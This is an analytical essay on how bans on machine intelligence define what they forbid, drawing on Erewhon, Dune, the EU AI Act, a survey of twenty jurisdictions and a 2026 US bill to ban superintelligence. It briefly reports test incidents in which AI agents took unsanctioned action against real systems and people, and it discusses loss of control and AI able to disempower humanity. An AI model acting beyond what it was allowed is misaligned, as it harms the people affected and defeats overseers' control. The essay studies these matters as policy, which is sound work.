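# Bans on Machine Intelligence and the Problem of Defining What Is Banned

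## What a ban on machine minds has to define

A ban on machine intelligence is a rule that forbids people to build, own or use some class of machine because of the mind it has or might come to have, but still allows ordinary machines. Such bans appeared first in fiction, in the imagined societies of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*. Real attempts since then include a United States bill, draft treaties, state laws on the legal standing of artificial intelligence (AI) and promises by AI companies. Each of these texts has to define a prohibited category, the set of machines or activities it forbids, without including the tools that people want to keep. A tool here is a machine that does what its user directs and has no aims or experiences of its own.

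### Objecting to what a machine is

Most prohibitions on technology are based on harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all treat certain risks as categorically intolerable, so states forbid the weapons outright instead of managing the danger. Even these strict bans depend on the weapons being dangerous, whereas someone who objects to a machine because of what it is would still object if every engineer agreed that it was safe.

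Objections like this are common. Smits (2006), in *Taming monsters*, treats the idea that new technologies are unnatural as central to public discomfort with them. Smits thinks better information about risk mostly fails to remove this discomfort and often polarises people further, although experts often assume it will work.

Institutions have a more practical reason for a ban. In *Mary Douglas*, their book on the anthropologist, Paul Richards and Perri 6 describe how institutions regulate social life by classifying. A rule applies once somebody has decided what sort of case this is: an outbreak or a pandemic, shocking abuse or a war crime. They add that every category in such rules produces anomalies. Many of the rules in courts, hospitals and public registries depend on the division between persons and things. A person can own property, give consent and commit a crime, while an owner can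 sell, repair or scrap a thing. If a machine could plausibly be classed as both, officials would have two sets of rules and no agreed way to choose between them. Forbidding the machine is one way to keep the rules as they are.

This problem is called ontological disruption, in which something that fits neither of two basic categories, such as person and thing, unsettles both. Philosophers of technology more often write about conceptual disruption. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues define it in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on socially disruptive technologies, as a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may lead people to revise it. Their plainest example is the mechanical ventilator, invented around the middle of the twentieth century, which kept some patients breathing and their hearts beating after they had lost all brain activity. Doctors could not say whether these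 patients were alive or dead, and the answer affected whether surgeons were allowed to take their organs for transplant. People kept using ventilators, and a medical committee eventually proposed a new concept, brain death. A ban on machine minds instead gives up the machine to preserve the existing category.

*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) sorts such cases into gaps, overlaps and misalignments, and social robots supply examples of all three. A gap occurs when no existing concept fits. For example, people may owe a robot some consideration although it resembles neither a reflective human nor a sentient animal. An overlap occurs when conflicting concepts both seem to apply, as "animate" and "inanimate" do to a lifelike machine. A misalignment is harder to spot, because the concept is easy to apply but has consequences that people would reject on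 reflection. The paper cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who warns that treating robots as if they were human could damage the ability to govern. On her view, the two grounds for a ban can coincide, because confusion over what a machine is may itself do harm.

Philosophers disagree about how deep the disruption goes. Tobias Rees, in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, claims that systems which learn from data have broken a distinction between humans and machines that dates from the 1630s, and that these systems sit between being and thing. He attributes the view that AI is just another tool to a defensive impulse, which may explain why people hold it but does not show that they are wrong. Löhr, in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023), asks whether the concepts change at all or whether people merely apply the same ones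 differently. Marchiori and Scharp, in *What is conceptual disruption?*, reject accounts based on uncertainty about how to apply a concept and instead describe disruption as an interruption in the concept's normal functioning. Löhr's question matters to anyone drafting a ban. A careful definition could settle how to apply "person" if only its application is unsettled, but if the concept itself is breaking down, cases will keep arising that a statute written in the old vocabulary cannot classify.

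How disruptive a machine is also depends on the categories a community already uses. Hopster and colleagues note that a robot that blurs the line between animate and inanimate disrupts little in a community that already ascribes agency to artefacts. If a treaty banned machines for blurring the line between person and thing, its signatories might therefore disagree about where that line is.

### Five properties that come apart

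Bans on machine minds tend to conflate five properties. Capability is how well a machine performs. Generality is the range of tasks it can perform. A machine's own aims are goals that neither its maker nor its user gave it. Consciousness is subjective experience; sentience, a narrower term, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Legal status is the machine's standing in law, especially whether it is a legal person, able to hold rights and duties. An ordinary human adult has all five in some measure, which is probably why the meanings of words like "mind" and "being" shift so easily from one property to another, but a machine may have only some of them.

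Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and capability is how well it does them. A pocket calculator outperforms any person at long division but can do almost nothing else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be general-purpose without being among the most capable of its day. Two terms that recur in proposed bans combine generality and capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Neither term implies anything about experience or rights.

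Aims need more care, because nearly all software has a goal in some sense. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly, from implicit ones, which an observer can deduce from a system's behaviour and which may arise from its training data. A spam filter has objectives by that standard, and nobody proposes to ban it for having them. People worry about systems that pursue something their operators did not ask for. Schwab and colleagues cite accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and two leading developers published these accounts in July 2026, and the Institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation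 runs. An agent might do this because it has acquired an aim of its own or because it is pursuing an assigned aim by unforeseen means, and we cannot tell which from a count of incidents.

None of this requires conscious experience. Rees argues that AI already has agency without life or consciousness, which earlier thinkers considered necessary for it. Conversely, a mouse very likely feels pain but cannot do long division. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Legal status is separate from all of these properties, because lawmakers or courts decide it. Corporations hold rights and duties without feeling anything, campaigners have proposed legal rights for rivers and forests, and most legal systems still class sentient animals as property.

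### The parts of a prohibition

Any prohibition has several parts, which the law on drinking and driving illustrates. The *target* is what lawmakers object to, here driving while impaired. Police cannot measure impairment directly at the roadside, so the law uses a *proxy*, a measurable property that stands in for the target. Here the proxy is the concentration of alcohol in the driver's blood. The *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which the rule begins to apply, 0.08 per cent in most American states. *Exemptions* exclude cases the rule would otherwise cover, as when a law excludes driving on private land. An *adjudicator*, here a court, decides whether a driver broke the rule, and a *penalty* follows if so.

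A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it was meant to cover. Most rules are both. A legal alcohol limit for drivers, for example, covers the practised drinker who is just over it but drives perfectly well, and misses the novice who is dangerous after one glass. Lowering the limit catches more dangerous novices but also more harmless drivers, and raising it catches fewer of both.

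Changing a threshold helps only if the proxy it measures tracks what the ban is meant to target. Some draft treaties use the computing power used to train a model, which has at least some connection with capability. It might have no connection with consciousness, in which case no threshold would be right. A blood test also leaves little to argue about, but a ruling on whether a machine has aims or experiences could depend almost entirely on who makes it.

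Four test machines make these errors easier to see. Three exist: a pocket calculator, a chess engine and a leading language-model agent, which generates text and uses software tools to carry out long tasks. The fourth is a hypothetical machine that is conscious but not very capable.

| Test machine | Capability | Generality | Aims of its own | Consciousness | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
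| Pocket calculator | Superhuman at arithmetic | None | None | None | Thing |
| Chess engine | Superhuman at chess | None | None; programmers set the goal of winning | None | Thing |
| Leading language-model agent | High on many tasks | Wide | Disputed | Disputed | Thing |
| Conscious but weak machine | Low | Low | Possibly, if it prefers some experiences to others | Yes, by stipulation | Thing, unless lawmakers decide otherwise |

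A ban on capability alone would cover the calculator and the chess engine, at least within their fields. A ban on consciousness would exempt both but cover the weak machine, which threatens nobody's control over anything. Whether a ban covers the language-model agent, the case most lawmakers have in mind, depends on which property in the table it names, and two of the agent's entries are unsettled.

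### The European Union's line at the lower end

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, already draws a legal boundary between AI and ordinary software. Apart from separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, it applies only to an "AI system" as defined in Article 3(1). Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that much of the Act does not apply to products outside this definition, and that a company that breaches the Act's prohibitions faces fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

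The European Commission breaks the definition of an AI system into seven elements. An AI system runs on a machine; is designed to work with some autonomy; may adapt after deployment; has explicit or implicit objectives; "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs"; produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions; and can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs. Most of these elements exclude very little. A program that waits for a person to type something in still has enough autonomy if it produces a result that nobody specified exactly. Adaptation is optional, and "machine" includes even quantum computers and living tissue that provides computing capacity.

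Under the European Commission's reading, whether software counts as an AI system depends almost entirely on whether it infers. The Commission interprets inference broadly enough to include the methods engineers use to build a system, and it accepts two kinds of method: machine learning, where the system learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, where it reasons from facts and rules that human experts have encoded. Software that only executes rules written by people is excluded, as are some systems that infer in a narrow way but have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), lists examples of excluded software, such as a program that optimises a telecommunications network's bandwidth and a database that sorts and filters records. The National Law Review adds spreadsheets,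 forecasts based on simple averages, and chess programs that rely solely on minimax, a method that searches through possible moves assuming the opponent always makes the best reply.

The Act's definition therefore excludes the calculator and covers the language-model agent. It excludes a chess engine that uses only minimax, even though such an engine can beat almost any human player on a fast computer. It covers a chess engine that learned to judge positions from data, and also a spam filter, which the Commission gives as an example of machine learning. The classification depends on how engineers built the software, not on how capable it is. The conscious but weak machine's experiences would make no difference, and it would count as an AI system only if it inferred.

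The boundary is also unclear in places. The guidelines list search and optimisation methods among the techniques that make something AI, and minimax is a search method. They exclude systems that improve on or speed up established methods such as logistic regression, yet an engineer can build a working spam filter with logistic regression. The Commission says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that each system needs its own assessment. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively.

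In *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, published by Conventus Law, the law firm Linklaters complains that the guidelines leave a lot unclear, but doubts that this matters much. It argues that the heavy duties apply only to a few narrow categories, and that the sophisticated technology in those categories will often clearly be an AI system. That is a fair defence of the Act, whose definition of an AI system can be loose because further tests, mostly about use, decide what is forbidden. A ban on machines for what they are would have no such tests, so its definition alone would have to decide what is forbidden.

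### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

Lawmakers elsewhere have also mostly regulated how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 working paper covers what they call AI middle-powers, jurisdictions that influence how AI is deployed and regulated but host no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the European Union and nineteen others, among them Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, and deliberately excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. They recorded each relevant provision from the primary text, using an AI model for help with much of the extraction, and had outside experts check the findings for every jurisdiction. They collected 101 instruments, including non-binding guidance and bills not yet passed, but excluded military and national-security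 rules.

The team sorted 127 prohibitions by target. A capability prohibition covers what a system can do, however it is used; a use prohibition covers a particular application; and an outcome prohibition covers a harmful result, regardless of design or intent. Ninety prohibitions address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, ten of which come from the United Arab Emirates. The scheme has no separate category for consciousness or legal personhood, so the counts don't measure how often lawmakers have tried to ban either in machines.

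The figures need some caution because the researchers chose the jurisdictions for their spread, not as a representative sample. They also generally counted one record per section of a text, so a high number shows dense drafting and not necessarily strong law. Still, counting rules are unlikely to explain a ratio of nearly four to one. An obvious reason for it is that legislatures are used to regulating the conduct of people and companies. Schwab and colleagues found the most prohibitions where lawmakers could add them to existing criminal law or online-safety regulation.

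The preference for regulating use delays enforcement. A regulator can test for a capability before a model reaches the public, but can enforce a rule on use only after somebody has misused the system. The existing capability prohibitions make little use of early testing, since none of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Fifty-six per cent do not specify who would notice a breach. Absolute bans do worse than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection.

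Definitions are just as patchy. Only 42 of the 101 instruments define general-purpose AI or a close equivalent, and just over two thirds of the 52 definitions the team collected omit generality, the capacity to perform a variety of tasks. Loss of control, the danger closest to a machine with aims of its own, appears in four different forms, no two of which share a threshold or a trigger. Emirati ethics documents forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales sets limits on self-replication and calls for real-time kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has developers commit not to proceed.

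## The bans in Erewhon and Dune

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune* each imagine a society that has already banned machine minds, in enough detail for a reader to test the rules. These invented histories are not evidence of how a real ban would fare, but a badly worded rule bans the wrong machines in fiction just as it would in law.

### The argument of "The Book of the Machines"

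The narrator of Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) crosses a mountain range into an unknown country, where a magistrate finds a watch in his pocket, looks at it with hatred and takes him to a museum full of broken steam engines, clocks and railway carriages. The narrator later learns that a professor once convinced the country that machines would supplant humanity. Three chapters consist mainly of his translation of the professor's treatise, "The Book of the Machines".

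The professor starts with the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. Anyone who saw it then would have denied that conscious creatures could develop there. If consciousness once arose from things that lacked it, he argues, a new kind of mind could arise too, as different from animal minds as those are from vegetables. He refuses to define this new mind because it would be too foreign for human experience to help.

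He then finds early signs of it in the most advanced machines. He grants that they have little consciousness now, but says the same is true of a mollusc, and that machines develop much faster than animals or plants. He answers the objection that machines act only mechanically by pointing to a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato that sends its shoots towards a cellar window. If such behaviour involves some consciousness, the most advanced machines already have the beginnings of it. If it involves none, conscious humans descend from unconscious things, and conscious machines could do the same. He also compares machines, which need human help to reproduce, to red clover, which needs the bumblebee.

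Many people also already serve machines, spending their whole lives stoking and tending them. But the professor thinks humanity would die out within six weeks if it lost every machine, so he asks people to destroy only the more advanced ones (Gillott, 2011, *Death by Mangle*).

He says he fears no existing machine, only what machines are becoming. He worries about safety, but he also objects to what the machines would be, however they behaved. He thinks future machines might treat people kindly, as people treat their domestic animals, but he still recoils from the idea that anything could surpass his race. He writes that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even his remotest ancestors had been anything but human.

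The professor's argument is weakest on boundaries. He asks "Who can draw any line?" and claims that an eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup, because both are devices for holding an egg. But a gradual series can still have very different ends. People can tell noon from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. He also treats the speed of mechanical progress as if machines were evolving by themselves, when engineers were redesigning them. His point about lines is more troublesome for a legislator, who has to draw one somewhere, and the treatise contains no method for deciding where.

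### The reply that machines are limbs

Only one Erewhonian makes a serious attempt to answer the professor, arguing that machines are extra limbs. Other animals keep all their limbs attached to their bodies, while the human being, a "machinate mammal", leaves some lying about and picks them up when needed. A man digging with a spade has, in effect, lengthened his forearm. On this view every machine is a tool, and machines are not a rival species because their development is part of human development. The theory suits the Erewhonian habit of ranking people by the mechanical work they can afford to command, as when the narrator's rich host is described as "a man of at least 500,000 horse-power".

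Gillott quotes this writer's own fear that machines would make people's powers so equal that the physically weak would survive and have children, until the body wasted away and left "nothing but soul and mechanism".

The limb theory works well for a spade, less well for a machine that keeps running when nobody is holding it, and even less well for one that might acquire aims of its own. The theory assumes that machines will keep doing what their users want, which the professor doubts.

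Butler did not believe the professor. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He told Darwin that he had worked it out for fun and put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd idea plausible. Some reviewers had taken the chapters as mockery of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, but Butler said he had been thinking of Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity that argues by analogy from nature. In another letter (no. 8361 in Darwin's correspondence), he promised Darwin a copy of the second edition, which would set the matter straight. In its preface, he denies any wish to laugh at Darwin and complains that no reviewer had spotted the obvious target for "the specious misuse of analogy", but he does not name Joseph Butler's book.

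Butler had an obvious motive for reassuring Darwin, whom he admired. Still, the history of the two arguments suggests that he took the reply more seriously than the attack. The attack grew out of *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he had sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The reply grew out of a second article for the same paper. In 1901 he recalled that the view in that article had eventually led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), a theory he still thought sound. This history does not settle whether the professor is right. Many people seriously accept some of his steps, such as the claim that consciousness arose from matter without it.

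### Banning machines by date

The professor asked his country to destroy every mechanical improvement of the previous 300 years and would have preferred 500. The Erewhonians settled on 271. According to the passage that Gillott quotes, the parties spent several years arguing over a kind of mangle, a laundry press in common use among washerwomen. They ruled that it was dangerous, and the 271-year limit was just long enough to cover it. They also forbade all further inventions and improvements. The law treats anyone who breaks this rule as having typhus fever, which is a grave offence because the country punishes illness as a crime. The narrator says everyone knows the diagnosis is a legal fiction.

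Erewhon's ban uses a machine's age as a proxy for how close it is to having a mind, with a threshold of 271 years. Officials do not have to decide whether a steam engine is conscious or might become so, only how long people have been using steam engines. An engineer cannot get around the rule with a redesign, because any new design is itself illegal. The ban also addresses the fear of what machines might become, because it stops their development.

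Erewhon's criterion for banning machines is a poor proxy for machine intelligence. The narrator's watch only tells the time, yet it is contraband. He judges the country to be no more advanced than twelfth- or thirteenth-century Europe, so in keeping out machine minds it has also given up several centuries of ordinary machinery.

The date also depends on an unstated judgement about which machines are dangerous. The Erewhonians argued about whether the mangle was dangerous, decided that it was, and then picked a cutoff that banned it. Butler never explains what the danger was. Gillott points out that in Victorian novels and magazines, poor people could earn a living with a mangle by taking in washing, and so stay out of the workhouse. Since poverty is a crime in Erewhon, he reads the ban on the mangle as a comment on the New Poor Law of 1834, which forced poor people into workhouses.

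Gillott goes further and suggests that Butler shared a eugenic wish to deprive weaker people of this living. This is harder to accept, because much of his evidence comes from other writers and he admits that the targets of Butler's satire are hard to identify. On either reading, a ban that was supposed to stop future minds harms the washerwomen.

Even with a cutoff date, officials still have to classify machines. The magistrate compares the narrator's watch with the old ones in the museum and finds that "the design was different, but the thing was clearly the same". Someone would have to judge in the same way whether a plough with a slightly better blade is an old machine, or whether it could be a forbidden improvement. In Project Gutenberg's text of the novel, the narrator also gives two versions of the rule. In one, the Erewhonians destroyed machinery that had not been in *use* for more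 than 271 years, and in the other they destroyed everything *invented* in that period. A device invented 300 years earlier but not used for its first century would be illegal under the first version and legal under the second. Butler cheerfully admitted that the book was inconsistent and blamed the Erewhonians.

A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" followed. It lasted years and, the narrator hears, halved the population. The Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion at the Colleges of Unreason insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in weaponry, and the war produced several new weapons. The same professors later stopped the victors from destroying every machine that was left. Butler is making fun of universities, but the episode also shows a real problem in drafting a ban. If enforcers may use forbidden machines to impose it, the ban has an exemption,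 even if it is unwritten. The victors also burned the engineers' workshops and all the treatises on mechanics. Generations later, when nobody cared any more, antiquarians worked out from the surviving fragments what the machines had been for.

### Banning machines by likeness

*Dune* (Herbert, 1965) is set in a far-future empire where people's ancestors destroyed their computers in a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. Many readers take the name as a reference to Samuel Butler. The revolt left a commandment in the empire's scripture, which the novel's glossary gives as "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The hero, Paul Atreides, quotes it in the first chapter with "a man's mind" in place of "a human mind". His examiner, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit religious order, replies that the scripture should have forbidden making a machine "to counterfeit a human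 mind".

The Reverend Mother's amendment would change what the rule covers. A machine can be like a mind in the results it produces, in the way it works or in having experiences, and the commandment leaves open which of these counts. The glossary describes the revolt as a crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots, so the rebels apparently took a broad view. "Counterfeit" is narrower, because a counterfeit has to pass for the real thing. The amended rule would not cover an adding machine, but it would cover a chatbot that poses as a person, which some modern rules on human-like services also target. A machine with a real mind would not be a counterfeit, so her wording might permit the machine that most troubles people who object to machine minds.

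A likeness test also needs a standard to compare the machine with. In the same scene, the Reverend Mother holds a poisoned needle to Paul's neck while a box inflicts pain on his hand. She will kill him as an animal if he pulls the hand out, and accept him as human if he endures the pain. "We Bene Gesserit sift people to find the humans," she says. Someone who believes that many people fail to be human would apply a rule about "a human mind" differently from someone who counts everyone as human.

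Unlike Erewhon's cutoff date, the likeness test does not ban a machine merely because it is new. Herbert's empire has starships, and the pain box is a sophisticated device that stimulates nerves. But somebody has to judge each doubtful machine, and the commandment does not specify who.

The commandment also does not match the Reverend Mother's own reason for it very closely. She says people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". Her complaint is about the power some people gained over others, and banning mind-like machines removes only one source of that power.

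People took over the machines' work. Schools began to train human abilities and produced, among others, the Mentats, whom O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a study of the novelist, describes as human computers. They memorise huge amounts of data and calculate probabilities from past events, partly by intuition. Navigators of the Spacing Guild, which has a monopoly on interstellar transport, combine advanced mathematics with a drug called melange that gives them limited foresight. A Mentat may do everything that a forbidden computer did, because the rule applies only to machines. The Reverend Mother approves of the revolt, saying that it "took away a crutch". Yet the empire now depends on these specialists, and O'Reilly notes that Paul sees the Guild as a parasite, unable to live without the drug its navigators rely on.

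Inventors in Herbert's novels repeatedly test the limits of the commandment. The glossary of the first novel mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst of the revolt and lead the empire in machinery. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the Ixians supply the emperor with a device that records his thoughts and are trying to build a machine that can do a navigator's job. In *Heretics of Dune* (1984), such machines are in use and have broken the Guild's monopoly. Each of these devices does one thing that a mind can do. The commandment does not say how much of a mind a machine must imitate to be banned, so the makers can argue that their devices are nothing like a whole mind.

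Herbert did not need to settle the matter, because the ban was not his main subject. He told O'Reilly that *Dune* began with the idea that superheroes are disastrous for people and a plan for a novel about the "messianic convulsions" of human societies. O'Reilly suggests that public fear of computers may also have inspired the revolt. He cites a 1968 newspaper article in which Herbert imagined people rising up at the turn of the century against computers whose data had been used to persecute dissenters. The article appeared three years after *Dune*, so it is weak evidence of what Herbert was thinking when he wrote the novel. O'Reilly thinks the revolt mattered to Herbert mainly because it forced people to develop their own mental abilities.

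### Both rules on the four test machines

If a country adopted Erewhon's rule in 2026, the cut-off would fall in 1755. The table applies that date and both versions of Herbert's commandment to the four test machines.

| Test machine | Date rule | "Likeness of a human mind" | "Counterfeit a human mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Banned | Banned if doing mental work is enough | Allowed |
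| Chess engine | Banned | Banned if doing mental work is enough | Allowed, unless someone passes it off as a human player |
| Leading language-model agent | Banned | Banned on most readings | Banned if it poses as a person |
| Conscious but weak machine | Banned | Depends on how human its experiences are | Probably allowed, since its mind is real |

The date rule bans all four machines, whether they are tools or possible minds. It would allow a mechanical calculator like those Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s but ban a pocket calculator that does the same sums.

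A conscious but weak machine is the hardest case for Herbert's ban on machines in the likeness of a human mind. Its experiences might resemble those of a mouse, or of nothing now alive, and then the ban would not cover it. Butler's professor expected machine minds to be utterly foreign to human experience, so the ban could miss the machines the professor feared.

The language-model agent learned from human writing and can produce text that readers mistake for a person's, so both versions of the commandment would ban it under most interpretations. But a developer could give it a flat, mechanical style and have it announce in every message that it is a machine. That might satisfy the Reverend Mother's version, and the agent would be just as capable.

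## The United States bill to ban artificial superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known appeal for a legal ban on superintelligence. Eleven months later, two members of Congress put a similar demand into a bill. Because the bill included prison sentences, they had to define superintelligence more exactly.

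### The Statement on Superintelligence

The statement calls in one sentence for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A short preamble welcomes AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring, and contrasts them with superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

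This is a high standard. A machine that outperformed most people at everything, or everyone at three quarters of cognitive tasks, would not meet it. The conditions for lifting the prohibition are vaguer. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or whether the public has consented, and scientists would have to agree before anyone had built the machine they were judging. The second condition, public consent, also goes beyond safety. If every expert thought superintelligence safe but most of the public still did not want it, the prohibition would stay, which suits people who object to superintelligence in itself.

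The signatories have little else in common. They include the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 other people have signed. Such a varied group could sign partly because the text is short and leaves so much open. Two signatories could easily disagree about whether a particular machine was superintelligent.

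The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In it, 64 per cent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never build it, and 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64 per cent includes both people who would wait for proof and people who oppose ever building it, so it is poor evidence of support for a permanent ban.

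### From "match" to "exceed"

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, proposed a permanent ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The published definition changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction.

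Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of humans in "a broad range" of fields or tasks. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, instead describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The bill's test is much the same as the release's but refers to "domains or tasks", according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

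Dropping "match" removes human-level machines from the ban. The first wording would have covered AGI, as usually defined, as well as superintelligence. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. People dispute what counts as AGI, but if Brockman was right, the first wording would have banned Astra, even though the bill was meant to prevent future machines.

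The word "exceed" is also a problem, because the bill sets no margin. Superintelligence usually means AI that *far* exceeds human ability, and the Future of Life Institute's statement uses the word "significantly". Under the bill's wording, a machine would qualify by being slightly better than people in enough fields. A company with a lawful human-level system might make it illegal through a routine upgrade and find out only afterwards.

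The change from "a broad range" to "most" raises the standard too. Twenty kinds of task out of several hundred might be a broad range, but "most" means more than half, so somebody has to decide what to count. Suppose officials listed six domains: writing, mathematics, programming, law, reading faces and finding one's way around a building. A model that beat people at the first four would exceed them in most domains. If officials split the last two into six skills, the same model would exceed people in four domains out of ten and be legal. Counting tasks as well as domains makes the list longer and easier to dispute.

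Neither version specifies which humans the machine is to be compared with. A leading language-model agent already does better than an average adult at programming, mathematics and a good deal of written professional work. If the average adult is the standard, a court could find that existing products exceed human performance in most domains, whereas far fewer machines would qualify if the standard is the best specialist in each field. For the companies, the choice between these readings could easily matter more than the change from "match" to "exceed". The 2025 statement avoids this problem by requiring a machine to outperform "all humans".

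The summary of 3 September also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed abilities. This phrase would prevent a company from avoiding the ban by training a superintelligence and then adding a filter that made it refuse difficult work. The press release of 23 September omits the phrase, perhaps only for brevity. Without it, a machine's legality could depend on a setting that its owner can quickly change. But the phrase requires a definition of "easily", since engineers can often improve a finished model considerably by giving it better software tools or more time to work on each problem.

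### An older definition in Senator Hawley's bill

Much of the 3 September wording resembles that of an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which the Republican Josh Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), the earlier bill would have the Department of Energy start a programme within 90 days of enactment to test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

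S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has all of three characteristics, or could easily be modified to have them. The system can work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control.

| Text | Standard | Breadth | Other criteria | What follows |
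|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None | A prohibition until two conditions are met |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Matches or exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks | Must also work autonomously and be potentially able to modify itself out of control | Study and advice to Congress |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | Or it can disempower humanity | A permanent ban |
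| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds humans | Most domains | Or it can destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban |

Sanders and Casar require only the middle characteristic. A system that answered questions well enough in enough fields, but never acted on its own, would be a superintelligence under their bill but not under S. 2938. Hawley's definition is closer to describing a machine with its own aims, although a user may have set even its "broad objectives".

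S. 2938 also needs a precise definition less, because it does not ban superintelligence. According to Congress Docket, the programme would help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence and propose options for government oversight. An official who misclassified a machine would produce a bad report, whereas the same mistake under the later bill could force a company to close.

### The power to destroy or disempower humanity

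A system that is not better than people at most things can still be banned under the second half of Sanders and Casar's definition, which covers AI with the power to destroy or disempower humanity. This half does not require generality, so a system that was superb at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else would qualify if that skill were enough to give it such power. The first half applies to any system that is better than people at most things, even a harmless one.

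The wording of the second half also changed. The 3 September text counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as disempowering humanity. The later release drops "undermining" and adds the destruction of humanity. Dropping "undermining" makes sense because people routinely accuse newspapers, foreign broadcasters and each other of undermining the government, and a program that wrote persuasive propaganda might have met that description. Adding destruction makes sense because, although killing everyone would presumably count as disempowering humanity, a criminal law should be explicit about it.

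The bill still lists overthrowing the federal government as one way of disempowering humanity. Nearly everyone lives outside the United States, so a coup in Washington would leave most people's governments in place. The example therefore lowers the standard considerably, from defeating all of humanity to defeating one country's government.

According to Stan, the bill covers only systems that can both plan the catastrophe and carry it out. This seems to exclude a tool that supplies one step of somebody else's plan, such as a program that designs a virus for a terrorist to make and release. Casar, however, also worries about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans", as he said in a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. The definition is about a system's power and does not mention its aims, so it includes a machine that can run a coup on a general's orders, whether or not the machine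 would ever start one itself.

The sponsors fear loss of human control, and their bill uses superior ability as a proxy for it. In a television clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar defines superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes beyond human ability "to control it or turn it off". This definition covers different machines from the bill's. A computer worm that has spread to millions of machines may be impossible to turn off, although it has little intelligence. A superintelligence that could always be turned off would meet the bill's definition but not Casar's. Sanders also gives loss of control as the reason for the ban. He asked the Associated Press, in a report that appears as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, whether people want a machine that could "act independently of human control".

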